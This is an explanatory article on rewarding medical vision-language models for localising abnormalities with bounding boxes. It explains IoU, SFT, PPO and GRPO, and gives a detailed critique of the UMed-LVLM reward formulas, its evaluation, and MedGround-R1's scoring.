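# Rewarding medical image models for localising abnormalities, and the risk of confident unsupported diagnoses

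## What does it mean for a medical image model to ground its answer?

A medical vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, along with some text, and produces text. The output may be an answer to a question, a diagnosis or a full draft of a radiology report. One practical reason for interest in automatic drafting is the widening gap between the demand for scans and the number of radiologists available to read them, described in *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* (Mamdouh, Attia and colleagues, 2025). The models write fluently, but they sometimes report findings that the image does not show.

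One proposed remedy is to train the model to mark the area of the image that supports its answer. Several research groups now do this with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scored well. Part of the score depends on whether the model marked the right area. The researchers hope that a model rewarded for locating its evidence will report fewer unsupported findings. This assumes that a model that marks the right area has also used that area to reach its answer.

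Localisation means stating where in the image something lies, while grounding means tying a statement to the part of the image that supports it. A correct location is evidence of grounding, but not proof. For example, an enlarged heart is in roughly the same place as any other heart, so a model could mark it fairly accurately from general knowledge of chests, without using the image.

### From scan to sentence

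The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a layout that many current systems share. A vision encoder, a network trained on images, turns the scan into lists of numbers that describe its visual features. A smaller connecting network converts those lists into visual tokens, which have the same form as the units a language model uses for words and pieces of words. The language model takes the visual tokens and the user's question and generates an answer one token at a time.

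Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, write the last step as a product of probabilities:

$$P(y \mid v, q) = P(y_1 \mid v, q) \times P(y_2 \mid v, q, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_n \mid v, q, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

Here $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $q$ for the question and $y$ for an answer of $n$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_n$. Each new token can depend on the image, the question and the tokens already written, but the formula does not fix how much each contributes. In almost any collection of chest X-ray reports, "normal" is likely to follow "the heart size is", and a model can learn that from the reports alone. So a model can write fluent, plausible text whether it uses the image closely or hardly at all.

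In an example from outside medicine, models often answer two when asked how many legs are visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) traces many such errors to patterns learned in training that override the picture. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped most on images that contradicted those patterns, which suggests that the models had received the visual information but answered from the learned patterns instead.

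Expectations also sway models' answers about medical images. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on images of typical and atypical anatomy. They then told the models that the anatomy was probably atypical, supplied the atypical answer, and asked for a different one only if the image gave direct evidence for it. This reversed the gap in performance between typical and atypical images, although the images themselves had not changed. The experiment cannot show whether the expectation takes over while a model processes the image or while it chooses its words.

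Attention maps, which show how strongly a network weights each area of the image, do not help much either. Mehmood and colleagues warn that neither these maps nor written rationales demonstrate, on their own, how a model reached its output.

### Four ways to go wrong

"The model got it wrong" covers several different failures, and a training method can repair one while leaving the others alone.

The most familiar failure is the hallucinated finding, which appears in the report but not in the image. It is harder to catch when the sentences around it are accurate. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (2026), a study of emergency patients, includes a 35-year-old man with chest discomfort. His X-ray showed an enlarged heart outline and fluid beside the left lung, and a CT scan confirmed fluid around both heart and lung. A model named MedVersa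 described the X-ray findings correctly, but it also reported a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) that he did not have.

In a second kind of failure the finding is real and the place is wrong. Suppose a film shows fluid at the base of the right lung, and the model writes "left pleural effusion" or draws its box over the left base. Radiological convention makes the slip easy, because the patient's right side appears on the left of the image. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, tested spatial judgement of this kind on abdominal CT slices that they had randomly rotated and flipped, with questions such as whether the left kidney lay below the stomach. All four models, of the 2024 generation, scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. On the left-right questions GPT-4o matched the picture 51 per cent of the time and matched textbook anatomy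 76 per cent of the time. When the researchers put lettered markers on the organs and left the organs' names out of the question, its accuracy rose above 85 per cent. GPT-4o could compare two positions in an image, then, and the names of the organs were what drew it back to the textbook. (Two of the other models, Janus Pro and Llama 3.2, showed no clear preference for textbook anatomy and did poorly even with markers on a blank background, so learned anatomy does not explain every failure.)

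A right answer reached without the image is the hardest failure to notice, because ordinary scoring counts it as a success. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, point out that a model can learn that certain phrasings in chest X-ray datasets almost always go with the answer "yes". Such a model can correctly answer "Is there cardiomegaly?" for a film that shows an enlarged heart without using the film. Researchers can detect this only by removing or replacing the image and checking whether the answer changes; the degree to which it does is the model's image dependence. In an extreme case, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, report that a text-only model came first on a chest X-ray question benchmark. They use "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied, and "hallucination" for invented detail within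 an otherwise valid task, such as a feature added to an image that was supplied.

The last case is a wrong answer stated with confidence, such as "right lower lobe pneumonia" for a normal chest film. Both the diagnosis and the calibration, meaning the agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right, have failed. Clinicians may not be able to expose a baseless answer by challenging it. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) gave a model 60 items from the Italian state medical examination, with either the real image or a blank one, and then disputed its diagnoses. A fabricated consensus against the answer overturned 94.4 per cent of diagnoses made with the real image and 98.1 per cent of those made without it. Vague doubt overturned 62.5 and 51.8 per cent, so the diagnoses made from a blank image were, if anything, harder to overturn under mild pressure, though 60 questions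 is a small sample.

These failures overlap. The false pneumothorax was a hallucinated finding, and if the report stated it without qualification, it was also a confident error. The term "unsupported diagnosis" can apply to more than one of these failures. It means a diagnosis, right or wrong, that does not rest on evidence in the image. A reward for correct locations directly affects only the second failure. It can affect the other three only by changing how the model uses the image, and any such effect has to be measured separately.

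### Boxes and overlap

The usual way to state a location is a bounding box, a rectangle around the area in question. Four numbers define it: the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the top left corner, then those of the bottom right corner, usually in pixels from the top left of the image. Researchers compare a predicted box with an expert's box using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical boxes.

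Suppose a radiologist marks a patch of pneumonia with the box (600, 500, 800, 700), and a model predicts (650, 550, 850, 750). Each box measures 200 by 200 pixels, so each has an area of 40,000. They overlap from 650 to 800 horizontally and from 550 to 700 vertically, a square of 150 by 150, or 22,500 pixels. The area they cover together is 40,000 + 40,000 − 22,500 = 57,500. Therefore

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{22{,}500}{57{,}500} \approx 0.39$$

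The predicted box is the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far right and a quarter of its height too low. It looks like a decent attempt, but it fails the threshold used in Acc@0.5, which many studies report. Acc@0.5 is the share of predicted boxes whose IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. If the model had erred only sideways, with (650, 500, 850, 700), the overlap would have been 30,000 pixels and the IoU 0.6, so the box would have passed.

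### Learning by imitation

Before any reinforcement learning, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which it imitates example answers. For each image and question there is a reference answer, and training raises the probability the model assigns to that answer, token by token. The quantity to minimise is

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(y^{*} \mid v, q)$$

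where $y^{*}$ is the reference answer. Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, the loss is a sum with one term for each token.

This training works well enough for prose, but it is mismatched to boxes because the model outputs their coordinates as text. Gundersen and colleagues point out that SFT matches strings of coordinates, while the real aim is geometric overlap.

The first coordinate of the radiologist's box is 600. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, its loss at the first digit depends only on the probability it gives to "6". Two models that give "6" the same probability therefore incur the same loss at that digit, even if one puts the rest on "5", on the way to writing 599, and the other puts it on "2", on the way to writing 200. With the other three coordinates correct, 599 gives an IoU of 0.995 and 200 gives 0.33. Judged as text, 200 even looks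 closer to 600, because it shares two digits with 600 and 599 shares none.

SFT can still be useful for localisation. Gundersen and colleagues found that strong SFT remained crucial to their chest X-ray model's performance, and that reinforcement learning added to it.

### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning scores the finished answer. The model writes out a box as four numbers, a short program calculates the IoU from them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The box at 599 now gets almost full marks, and the box at 200 gets a third.

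Two algorithms recur in this field. The older is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for tasks such as simulated robot control. Its central quantity is the advantage, $\hat{A}$, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. In a language model, each generated token is an action. To estimate what to expect, PPO trains a second network, the value function, alongside the model. It then maximises the average, over the sampled tokens, of

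$$\begin{cases} \hat{A} \times \min(\rho,\ 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A} \geq 0 \\ \hat{A} \times \max(\rho,\ 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A} < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of the token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The bounds $1+\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, known as clipping, limit how far one round of training can move the model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage gains nothing further once its probability passes 0.12. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with that setting and −0.39 with no restraint at all, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

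Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, keeps the clipping and drops the value function. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, this saves the memory that the extra network would occupy. In its place GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group as the standard of comparison. If answer $i$ receives reward $R_i$ and the group has $G$ answers, its advantage is

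$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Four answers to one chest X-ray question might receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their squares average 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the advantages in the second column below. The other two columns repeat the calculation for a group whose rewards are half as large.

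| Reward, first group | Advantage | Reward, second group | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.1 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.3 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | +1.34 | 0.4 | +1.34 |

The advantages are identical because they depend only on how an answer compares with the others in its group. Training makes an answer with a reward of 0.4 less likely in the first group and much more likely in the second. If the rewards are IoU values, every box in the second group falls below the 0.5 threshold, but training still makes the best one more likely.

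That is useful early on, when all the boxes are poor and the model needs a direction in which to improve. It fails when the answers tie. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all the sampled answers succeed, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. This happens, for example, when four boxes all miss the abnormality and each has an IoU of 0. Larger groups make ties less likely but require more computing; Gundersen and colleagues sampled eight answers for each prompt. They also included a small penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, a common safeguard in both algorithms.

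### Where the score comes from

Designers using PPO or GRPO must decide separately what deserves a high score. They can score outputs with a reward function, which is a rule such as "calculate the IoU with the radiologist's box", or a reward model, which is a network trained to score outputs, typically from examples of better and worse answers. Some schemes fall in between, such as RadCliQ, which Gundersen and colleagues used to score written reports. It is a fixed formula whose inputs include the outputs of trained language networks.

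Most localisation rewards are rules that a program computes from annotated boxes. Such a rule takes little compute and gives repeatable scores, and persuasive wording cannot raise them. However, it checks only the coordinates, not how the model arrived at them. The choice of what to reward matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that when only the final answer is scored, accuracy can rise while the model's use of the image weakens.

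Seven public datasets supply much of the material for this research, including annotated boxes and answer keys. MIMIC-CXR contains about 377,000 chest X-rays with their reports. Chest ImaGenome provides boxes for anatomical regions on chest X-rays, such as the heart or a lung zone, and VinDr-CXR provides boxes around abnormalities. The other four consist of images with questions and answers. SLAKE covers radiology, with questions in English and Chinese. VQA-RAD also covers radiology, with questions that clinicians wrote. PathVQA covers pathology. PMC-VQA takes its images from articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers.

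## How does a reward for localising abnormalities work?

UMed-LVLM is a medical vision-language model whose training included a reward for drawing the right box around an abnormality. Zhou, Song and Shen (2025), in *Improving Medical Large Vision-Language Models with Abnormal-Aware Feedback*, trained it in two stages, starting from MedVInT, an existing model for answering questions about medical images. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on images with boxes and written explanations. The second was reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the relevance of the answer, the accuracy of the box, and the attention the model gave to the abnormal area. They added the second stage because they thought imitating examples does not directly guide a model to focus on abnormal regions.

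Average accuracy on the test images rose from 0.17 to 0.75, but most of that rise came from the first stage. The attention reward, as printed, does not measure attention.

### 5,817 images, all of them abnormal

Zhou and colleagues assembled the training data, the Medical Abnormalities Unveiling (MAU) dataset, from parts of five existing collections. Each image has a category and a box around the abnormal area.

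| Source | Type of image | Categories | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLesion | CT slices | 9 | 1,584 | 396 |
| KidneyStone | CT of the kidneys | 1 | 843 | 211 |
| NIH | Chest X-rays | 14 | 787 | 197 |
| TBX11K | Chest X-rays | 1 | 639 | 160 |
| KVASIR | Endoscopic images of the gut | 1 | 800 | 200 |
| Total | | 26 | 4,653 | 1,164 |

In four of the sources, the categories name a finding, such as tuberculosis, a kidney stone or a polyp, but in DeepLesion they name a part of the body, such as the lung, abdomen or pelvis. A correct "diagnosis" on a DeepLesion image therefore gives the lesion's location in the body but not its type.

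None of the 26 categories is "normal". The full TBX11K collection includes healthy chests and chests with other illnesses, but MAU lists only one class from it.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to write an answer for each image. They gave it the image, the correct category and the correct box, and asked for a response that included both the category and the box. A second prompt had it rearrange the response to state first whether there is an abnormality, then the box, then the type. They supplied the correct answers because GPT-4V named the right category for only 31 per cent of the test images without help. This arrangement also shows in UMed-LVLM's own output, where one answer about a chest X-ray begins "Based on the provided information", although the user had provided only the image and a question.

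Three doctoral students specialising in medicine then reviewed all the generated text. They found errors in 13 samples, about one in 450, and corrected them by hand. Two of the examples that Zhou and colleagues print suggest that the true error rate was higher.

In the first example, the box for a tuberculosis lesion extends from 60 to 90 per cent of the way down the image, but the text places the lesion in the upper lobes of the lungs, "which is a common site for tuberculosis". In the second, the text places a patch of pleural thickening in the right half of the chest, but the box starts 62 per cent of the way across from the left edge. On a film displayed in the usual way, that is the patient's left side. Two examples cannot establish an error rate, but they show a problem that the localisation reward could not correct. The reward depends only on the coordinates, so a model can receive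 the full reward for a box even if its text places the lesion somewhere else.

### Three scores for each answer

The model trained by imitation for four passes through the data, then by reinforcement learning for one pass. During reinforcement learning, it generated eight responses for each image and question, and each response received three scores.

The relevance reward is the hardest to reconstruct. Zhou and colleagues define it as

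$$r_{\text{rel}} = A + r_{\text{LLM}}, \qquad A = Q - V$$

Here $r_{\text{LLM}}$ is a language model's score for how relevant the response is. The paper does not identify that language model, its instructions or its scale. $Q$ estimates the reward to expect from the response the model gave, $V$ is the output of PPO's value function, and $A$ is the advantage. Ordinary PPO calculates the advantage from the reward, but here the reward also includes the advantage, so the definition is circular unless the program takes $A$ from an earlier step.

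The abnormal localisation reward is much simpler. It is the IoU of the predicted box and the annotated one:

$$r_{\text{loc}} = \text{IoU}(\text{predicted box}, \text{true box})$$

A crude guess scores higher when the abnormality fills more of the image. One polyp in MAU fills 32 per cent of its image, while one CT lesion fills 0.17 per cent. A box around the whole image would score 0.32 for the polyp and 0.0017 for the CT lesion.

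The vision relevance reward is meant to measure whether the model attends to the abnormal area when it names the abnormality. The vision encoder divides an image into small squares called patches. When the network processes a word, it uses a list of numbers for that word (its query vector, $Q_i$) and a list for each patch (its key vector, $K_j$). For each patch, it takes the dot product of the two vectors, divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each, and takes the exponential, so that a closer match gives a larger positive number. It then divides each result by the total over all the patches to get shares that add up to 1.

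Zhou and colleagues add up these shares over the set $N$ of words for the abnormality and the set $\bar{N}$ of patches in the abnormal area:

$$r_{\text{att}} = \sum_{i \in N} \sum_{j \in \bar{N}} \frac{\exp(Q_i \cdot K_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{k \in \bar{N}} \exp(Q_i \cdot K_k / \sqrt{d})}$$

The denominator sums over $\bar{N}$, the abnormal patches, when it should sum over the whole image. For each word, the sum over $j$ adds up the same terms as the denominator, so the result is always 1, wherever the model's attention goes. The whole expression therefore reduces to the number of words in $N$.

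Suppose an image has four patches, the abnormality covers the first two, and the exponentials for the word "polyp" are 3, 1, 5 and 1. The exponentials for the abnormal patches sum to 4 out of a total of 10, so a denominator over the whole image gives a reward of 0.40. If training raised the first two numbers to 12 and 4, the reward would rise to 16/22, or 0.73, which is the behaviour the authors describe. With the printed denominator, the reward is 1 both before training (4/4) and after it (16/16).

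This may be only a misprint. A program would most naturally take the attention weights straight from the network, which normally has already divided them by a total that includes the rest of the image. But the mistake involves more than one stray symbol, because the first version of *Training Medical Large Vision-Language Models with Abnormal-Aware Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Shen, 2025) sets the calculation out in separate steps and describes the set in the denominator, in words, as all the abnormal patches. The formula is unchanged in the version published at the ACL conference that July. The code would show which calculation was used, but the abstract ends with "Our code and data release at URL" and gives no address.

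Even with the denominator corrected, a response could still raise its score by using more words for abnormalities, because the formula adds up the words' scores instead of averaging them. Three words at 0.40 each total 1.20, while a single word at 0.73 totals 0.73. The formula actually counts tokens, so a long disease name that the model splits into several tokens scores higher than a short one.

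### Adding the scores together

To give the box and the attention equal weight, Zhou and colleagues divide each of those two scores by the highest value among the eight responses, and then add everything up:

$$r = r_{\text{rel}} + \frac{r_{\text{loc}}}{\max(r_{\text{loc}})} + \frac{r_{\text{att}}}{\max(r_{\text{att}})}$$

As a result, the best of the eight boxes earns 1, however bad it is. If the best IoU is 0.08, that box earns as much as a perfect box would on an easier image. Even the box around the whole CT slice, with its IoU of 0.0017, would earn 1 if the other seven responses missed the lesion. Scoring boxes only relative to one another can help early in training, as it does in GRPO, but the localisation score no longer measures whether the best box was good enough to show to a doctor. When all eight boxes miss, the formula divides zero by zero, and the paper does not explain what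 happens then.

The table below gives a worked example with two invented responses to a difficult image. Response A uses one abnormality word and has the better box. Response B uses three such words, with weaker attention for each. The example assumes that the highest scores in the group come from these two responses, and it leaves out the relevance reward.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
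| IoU | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Localisation score after division | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Abnormality words | 1 | 3 |
| Attention on the abnormal area, per word | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Attention score after division, whole-image denominator | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Attention score after division, printed denominator | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Total, whole-image denominator | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| Total, printed denominator | 1.33 | 1.50 |

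A scores slightly higher than B with the whole-image denominator, but B scores higher with the printed one because it uses more abnormality words, even though its box is worse and its attention is more scattered.

The example does not require knowing whether either response names the right disease. The localisation score does not depend on the diagnosis. The attention score depends on it only if $N$ is limited to words for the correct category, and the paper's description, "tokens associated with identified textual abnormalities", does not make clear whether it is. The only other part of the reward that could check the diagnosis is the language model's relevance score, which measures relevance rather than correctness.

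The total then goes into a modified form of PPO, which maximises the average of

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} + c_1 r - c_2 L_{\text{VF}} + c_3 S$$

The first term, $L_{\text{CLIP}}$, is PPO's clipped objective. $L_{\text{VF}}$ is the error of the value function, and $S$ is the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more varied responses. The added term, $c_1 r$, is odd, at least for the box, because the IoU of a finished response is already fixed when the program updates the model, and adding a fixed number to an objective does not change which network settings maximise it. The localisation reward can therefore work only by changing the advantages inside $L_{\text{CLIP}}$, as a reward does in ordinary PPO. It probably does so, because Zhou and colleagues update $Q$ using the reward.

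### What counts as a correct answer

The MAU tests measure accuracy as the share of responses that include the correct category of abnormality. Nothing else in the response affects the score. If a chest film shows tuberculosis, a response that mentions tuberculosis is correct even if it also reports a pneumothorax that is not there. Zhou and colleagues do not report a rate of hallucinated findings or a measure of calibration, and they do not measure how much the model's responses depend on the image.

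If the attention reward favours responses with more words for abnormalities, it could raise accuracy just by giving each response more chances to include the right one. It would also tend to increase hallucinated findings, and that increase would not show up in the accuracy figure.

The composition of the test set makes high scores easier still. Three of the five sources have one category each. A program that answered "kidney stone" for every KidneyStone image, "polyp" for every KVASIR image and "tuberculosis" for every TBX11K image would score 1.00 on all three. On the other two sources, naming the commonest category every time would score at least 1/9 and 1/14. The average over the five sources would be at least

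$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{14}}{5} \approx 0.64$$

Such a program would need to know only which collection an image came from. The model isn't given this information, so it has to tell the two sets of chest X-rays apart, and the two sets of CT slices. But it could do so partly from differences in how each collection's images look, and a kidney scan or an endoscopic photograph is easy to recognise. A score of 0.99 on kidney stones therefore does not show that the model can tell a kidney with a stone from a healthy one.

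### Where the improvement came from

Zhou and colleagues compare the finished model with several versions that lack part of the training. The figures below are accuracies on the MAU test images, and the last column is the unweighted average across the five sources.

| Training | DeepLesion | KidneyStone | KVASIR | NIH | TBX11K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVInT, no training on MAU | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
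| SFT | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| SFT and ordinary PPO | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| UMed-LVLM without the attention reward | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| UMed-LVLM without the localisation reward | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| UMed-LVLM | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The score rose from 0.17 to 0.75, a gain of 58 percentage points that the abstract describes as a 58 per cent improvement over the baseline. The baseline is MedVInT before any training on MAU data. SFT alone accounts for 50 of the 58 points, ordinary PPO adds 2, and the new rewards add 6.

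The six-point gain over ordinary PPO amounts to roughly 76 more correct answers on 1,164 test images. About 36 of those are on DeepLesion, where the task is to name the part of the body. On the NIH chest X-rays, which have the widest range of findings and are arguably closest to ordinary diagnosis, the finished model is right 37 per cent of the time.

Zhou and colleagues ran two ablations, removing one reward at a time. With the localisation reward but not the attention reward, the average is 0.71, two points above ordinary PPO. With the attention reward but not the localisation reward, it is 0.72. On the NIH images, accuracy was 0.30 both with ordinary PPO and with the localisation reward added, while the attention reward raised it to 0.35. The localisation reward, the more direct of the two because it rewards the box, therefore improved diagnosis less than the attention reward, whose formula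 is in doubt. The ablations don't show which formula the program used, because a working attention reward would raise accuracy, but so might a simple count of abnormality words. The comparisons are also imperfect because there is no version without the relevance reward, and Zhou and colleagues do not specify what reward their ordinary PPO used.

If the five groups of test images are treated as random samples and the two models' errors as independent, the standard error of the difference between two of these averages is about 1.5 points. The six-point gain over ordinary PPO is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the two-point gain from ordinary PPO itself and the one-point difference between the ablations could be. This estimate accounts only for chance in which images were in the test set. Reinforcement learning results can also vary between training runs, and Zhou and colleagues report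 no repeated runs.

A more serious doubt concerns the choice of settings. The authors tried five pairs of values for $c_1$ and $c_2$, the weights on the reward and on the value function's error:

| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Average accuracy on MAU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

The published result is the best of the five. Researchers normally choose settings on a separate validation set, so that the test images stay unseen until the end. MAU appears to have none, since its 4,653 training images and 1,164 test images add up to all 5,817. It seems the authors chose the setting by its score on the test images, which would make 0.75 too optimistic. The scores also vary across the five settings by as much as the whole gain from the new rewards, and at the lowest-scoring setting UMed-LVLM does no better than ordinary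 PPO.

### Images unlike those in training

The gains look larger when the test images differ from the training images. Zhou and colleagues left some categories or whole sources out of training, then tested the models on those. They also trained models on one type of image and tested them on the other two.

| Test | MedVInT | SFT | SFT and PPO | UMed-LVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLesion abdomen, left out | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
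| DeepLesion lung, left out | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| DeepLesion pelvis, left out | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| All of TBX11K, left out | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| All of DeepLesion, left out | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Trained on CT only | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Trained on endoscopy only | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Trained on X-rays only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

In most rows, UMed-LVLM scores around twice as high as the SFT model or better, while ordinary PPO does no better than SFT and often slightly worse. This should be the best evidence for the rewards. A model that has never trained on TBX11K cannot have learned to associate the look of that dataset's films with the word "tuberculosis", so the authors interpret a high score as suggesting a more general ability to recognise abnormal areas.

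These accuracies are inconsistent with the earlier ones, though. MedVInT in the first column was not trained on MAU, so leaving data out of the MAU training cannot affect it, yet it scores 0.29 on DeepLesion in the main comparison and 0.08 here. The last three rows have the same problem. MedVInT scored at least 0.08 on every CT and X-ray source in the main comparison but scores 0.04 on CT and X-rays together here, which is impossible for an average of the same results. Zhou and colleagues may have used different images, questions or scoring for these tests, but they do not mention any change. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is safer to compare models within a row than to compare these accuracies with the main results.

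The row for endoscopy is also surprising. The MAU training set contains 800 endoscopic images, all in one category, yet training on them apparently brought accuracy to 0.31 on CT and X-rays, which show entirely different abnormalities. A general skill in finding abnormal areas could explain some of this, as could a habit of naming more candidate findings in each response, which would raise accuracy as measured here.

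UMed-LVLM also did better than MedVInT on several public benchmarks. It scored 74.9 per cent against 69.3 on the open questions in VQA-RAD, and 42.6 against 39.2 on multiple-choice questions in PMC-VQA. On a set of skin images, which MAU does not include, it scored 84.1 against 80.0. The paper gives no results on these tests for the version with SFT alone, so the improvement could come from the additional training images, the rewards or both.

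### How good were the boxes?

Zhou and colleagues report surprisingly little about the accuracy of UMed-LVLM's boxes, given that the model is built around localisation. They publish no table of IoU or Acc@0.5, either for the finished model or for the versions without the localisation reward. The only evidence is one point on a graph, from a test in which they supplied the model with boxes of varying quality, and two cases that they describe as randomly sampled. In those cases, UMed-LVLM's box had an IoU of 0.46 for a tuberculosis lesion and 0.44 for a polyp, while GPT-4V scored 0 and 0.20 on the same images. UMed-LVLM was closer both times, but neither of its boxes would pass at the usual threshold of 0.5. Zhou and colleagues don't give the same measurement for the SFT model, so readers can't tell whether the localisation reward improved the boxes.

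## How should a predicted box be scored?

The localisation reward in UMed-LVLM was the plain IoU of the predicted box, divided by the best IoU in the group. Other researchers have tested different scoring rules, mostly on a narrower task in which the user names a structure or an abnormality and the model answers with coordinates. These experiments show fairly clearly how a reward affects the predicted box, but very little about its other effects, because the score doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

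A common alternative to plain IoU is a pass mark. A box earns 1 if its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.5, and otherwise earns nothing:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if IoU} \geq \tau \\ 0 & \text{if IoU} < \tau \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the average reward is simply Acc@0.5.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same, and a pass mark makes such ties more likely. If the pass mark is an IoU of 0.5 and a model samples eight boxes for one image that all fall below it, every box scores 0, even if one reached 0.45 and another was in the wrong lung. Yang, Qin and colleagues (*MedLoc-R1*, 2026) call this problem reward sparsity and argue that small, blurred abnormalities make it severe in medical images.

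A rough calculation shows how common it can be. Yang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose vision-language model. Before any medical training, 9.74 per cent of its boxes passed the 0.5 mark on TN3K, a collection of thyroid ultrasound images. If every image were equally hard, the chance that eight attempts all fail would be

$$(1 - 0.0974)^8 \approx 0.44$$

The true share is probably higher, because a few easy images account for many of the successes and the model fails almost every time on the rest. Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Locate*, found this kind of clustering in a much stronger model. They sampled eight answers to each of 128 training questions from their four hardest tasks, and 67.7 per cent of the answers passed. If failures were independent, all eight answers would fail on about one question in 8,400, but they all failed on 20 of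 the 128.

A fixed pass mark has a similar weakness when the model usually passes. At a pass rate of 94 per cent, the same calculation gives a 61 per cent chance that all eight boxes earn 1 and tie. The reward then does little to improve a box from 0.55 to 0.90.

Plain IoU avoids most of these ties, since it separates 0.45 from 0.05 and 0.90 from 0.55. A group still ties if every box misses the target completely.

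### Scoring the contents of the box

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *MedGround-R1*, kept the pass mark and added a second score to separate the failures. They cut out the part of the image inside the predicted box and gave it, along with the user's phrase, to MedCLIP, a trained network that converts medical images and text into comparable lists of numbers. If $u$ is the list for the cropped region and $w$ the list for the phrase, the total reward is

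$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{pass}} + \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout, and $R_{\text{pass}}$ is the pass-mark reward at 0.5. Both are computed by rules. The last term is the cosine similarity between the region and the phrase, with MedCLIP used as a reward model.

Xu and colleagues argue that a misplaced box containing the right kind of tissue should score higher than a box that is wrong in both respects. The similarity score lets GRPO compare boxes even when they all fail. However, GRPO rescales the scores, so if four boxes fail the pass mark and MedCLIP gives them 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24, their advantages are the same as if the scores had been 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A difference of 0.01 may be noise, but it can have a large effect on training. The crop also leaves out much of the information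 about position. If the phrase is "left pleural effusion" and the box contains fluid on the right, MedCLIP may be unable to detect the error.

The main experiments used MS-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with phrases from reports and matching boxes. Xu and colleagues kept only the phrases with a single box, which left 890 examples. The table gives IoU as a percentage.

| Training on MS-CXR | Mean IoU | Acc@0.5 |
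|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1,000 steps | 68.65 | 74.18 |
| SFT, 3,000 steps | 56.26 | 67.50 |
| GRPO, pass mark without MedCLIP | 72.14 | 76.46 |
| GRPO, MedCLIP without pass mark | 2.66 | not given |
| GRPO, pass mark and MedCLIP | 79.02 | 83.12 |

All the GRPO models in the table trained for 5,000 steps and received the format reward. The pass mark alone raised Acc@0.5 by 2.3 points over the better SFT model, and the MedCLIP score added another 6.7. Part of the advantage over SFT came from the reasoning template, which had the model write coordinates after each region it mentioned. With an ordinary template, the model trained on the full reward scored 81.09.

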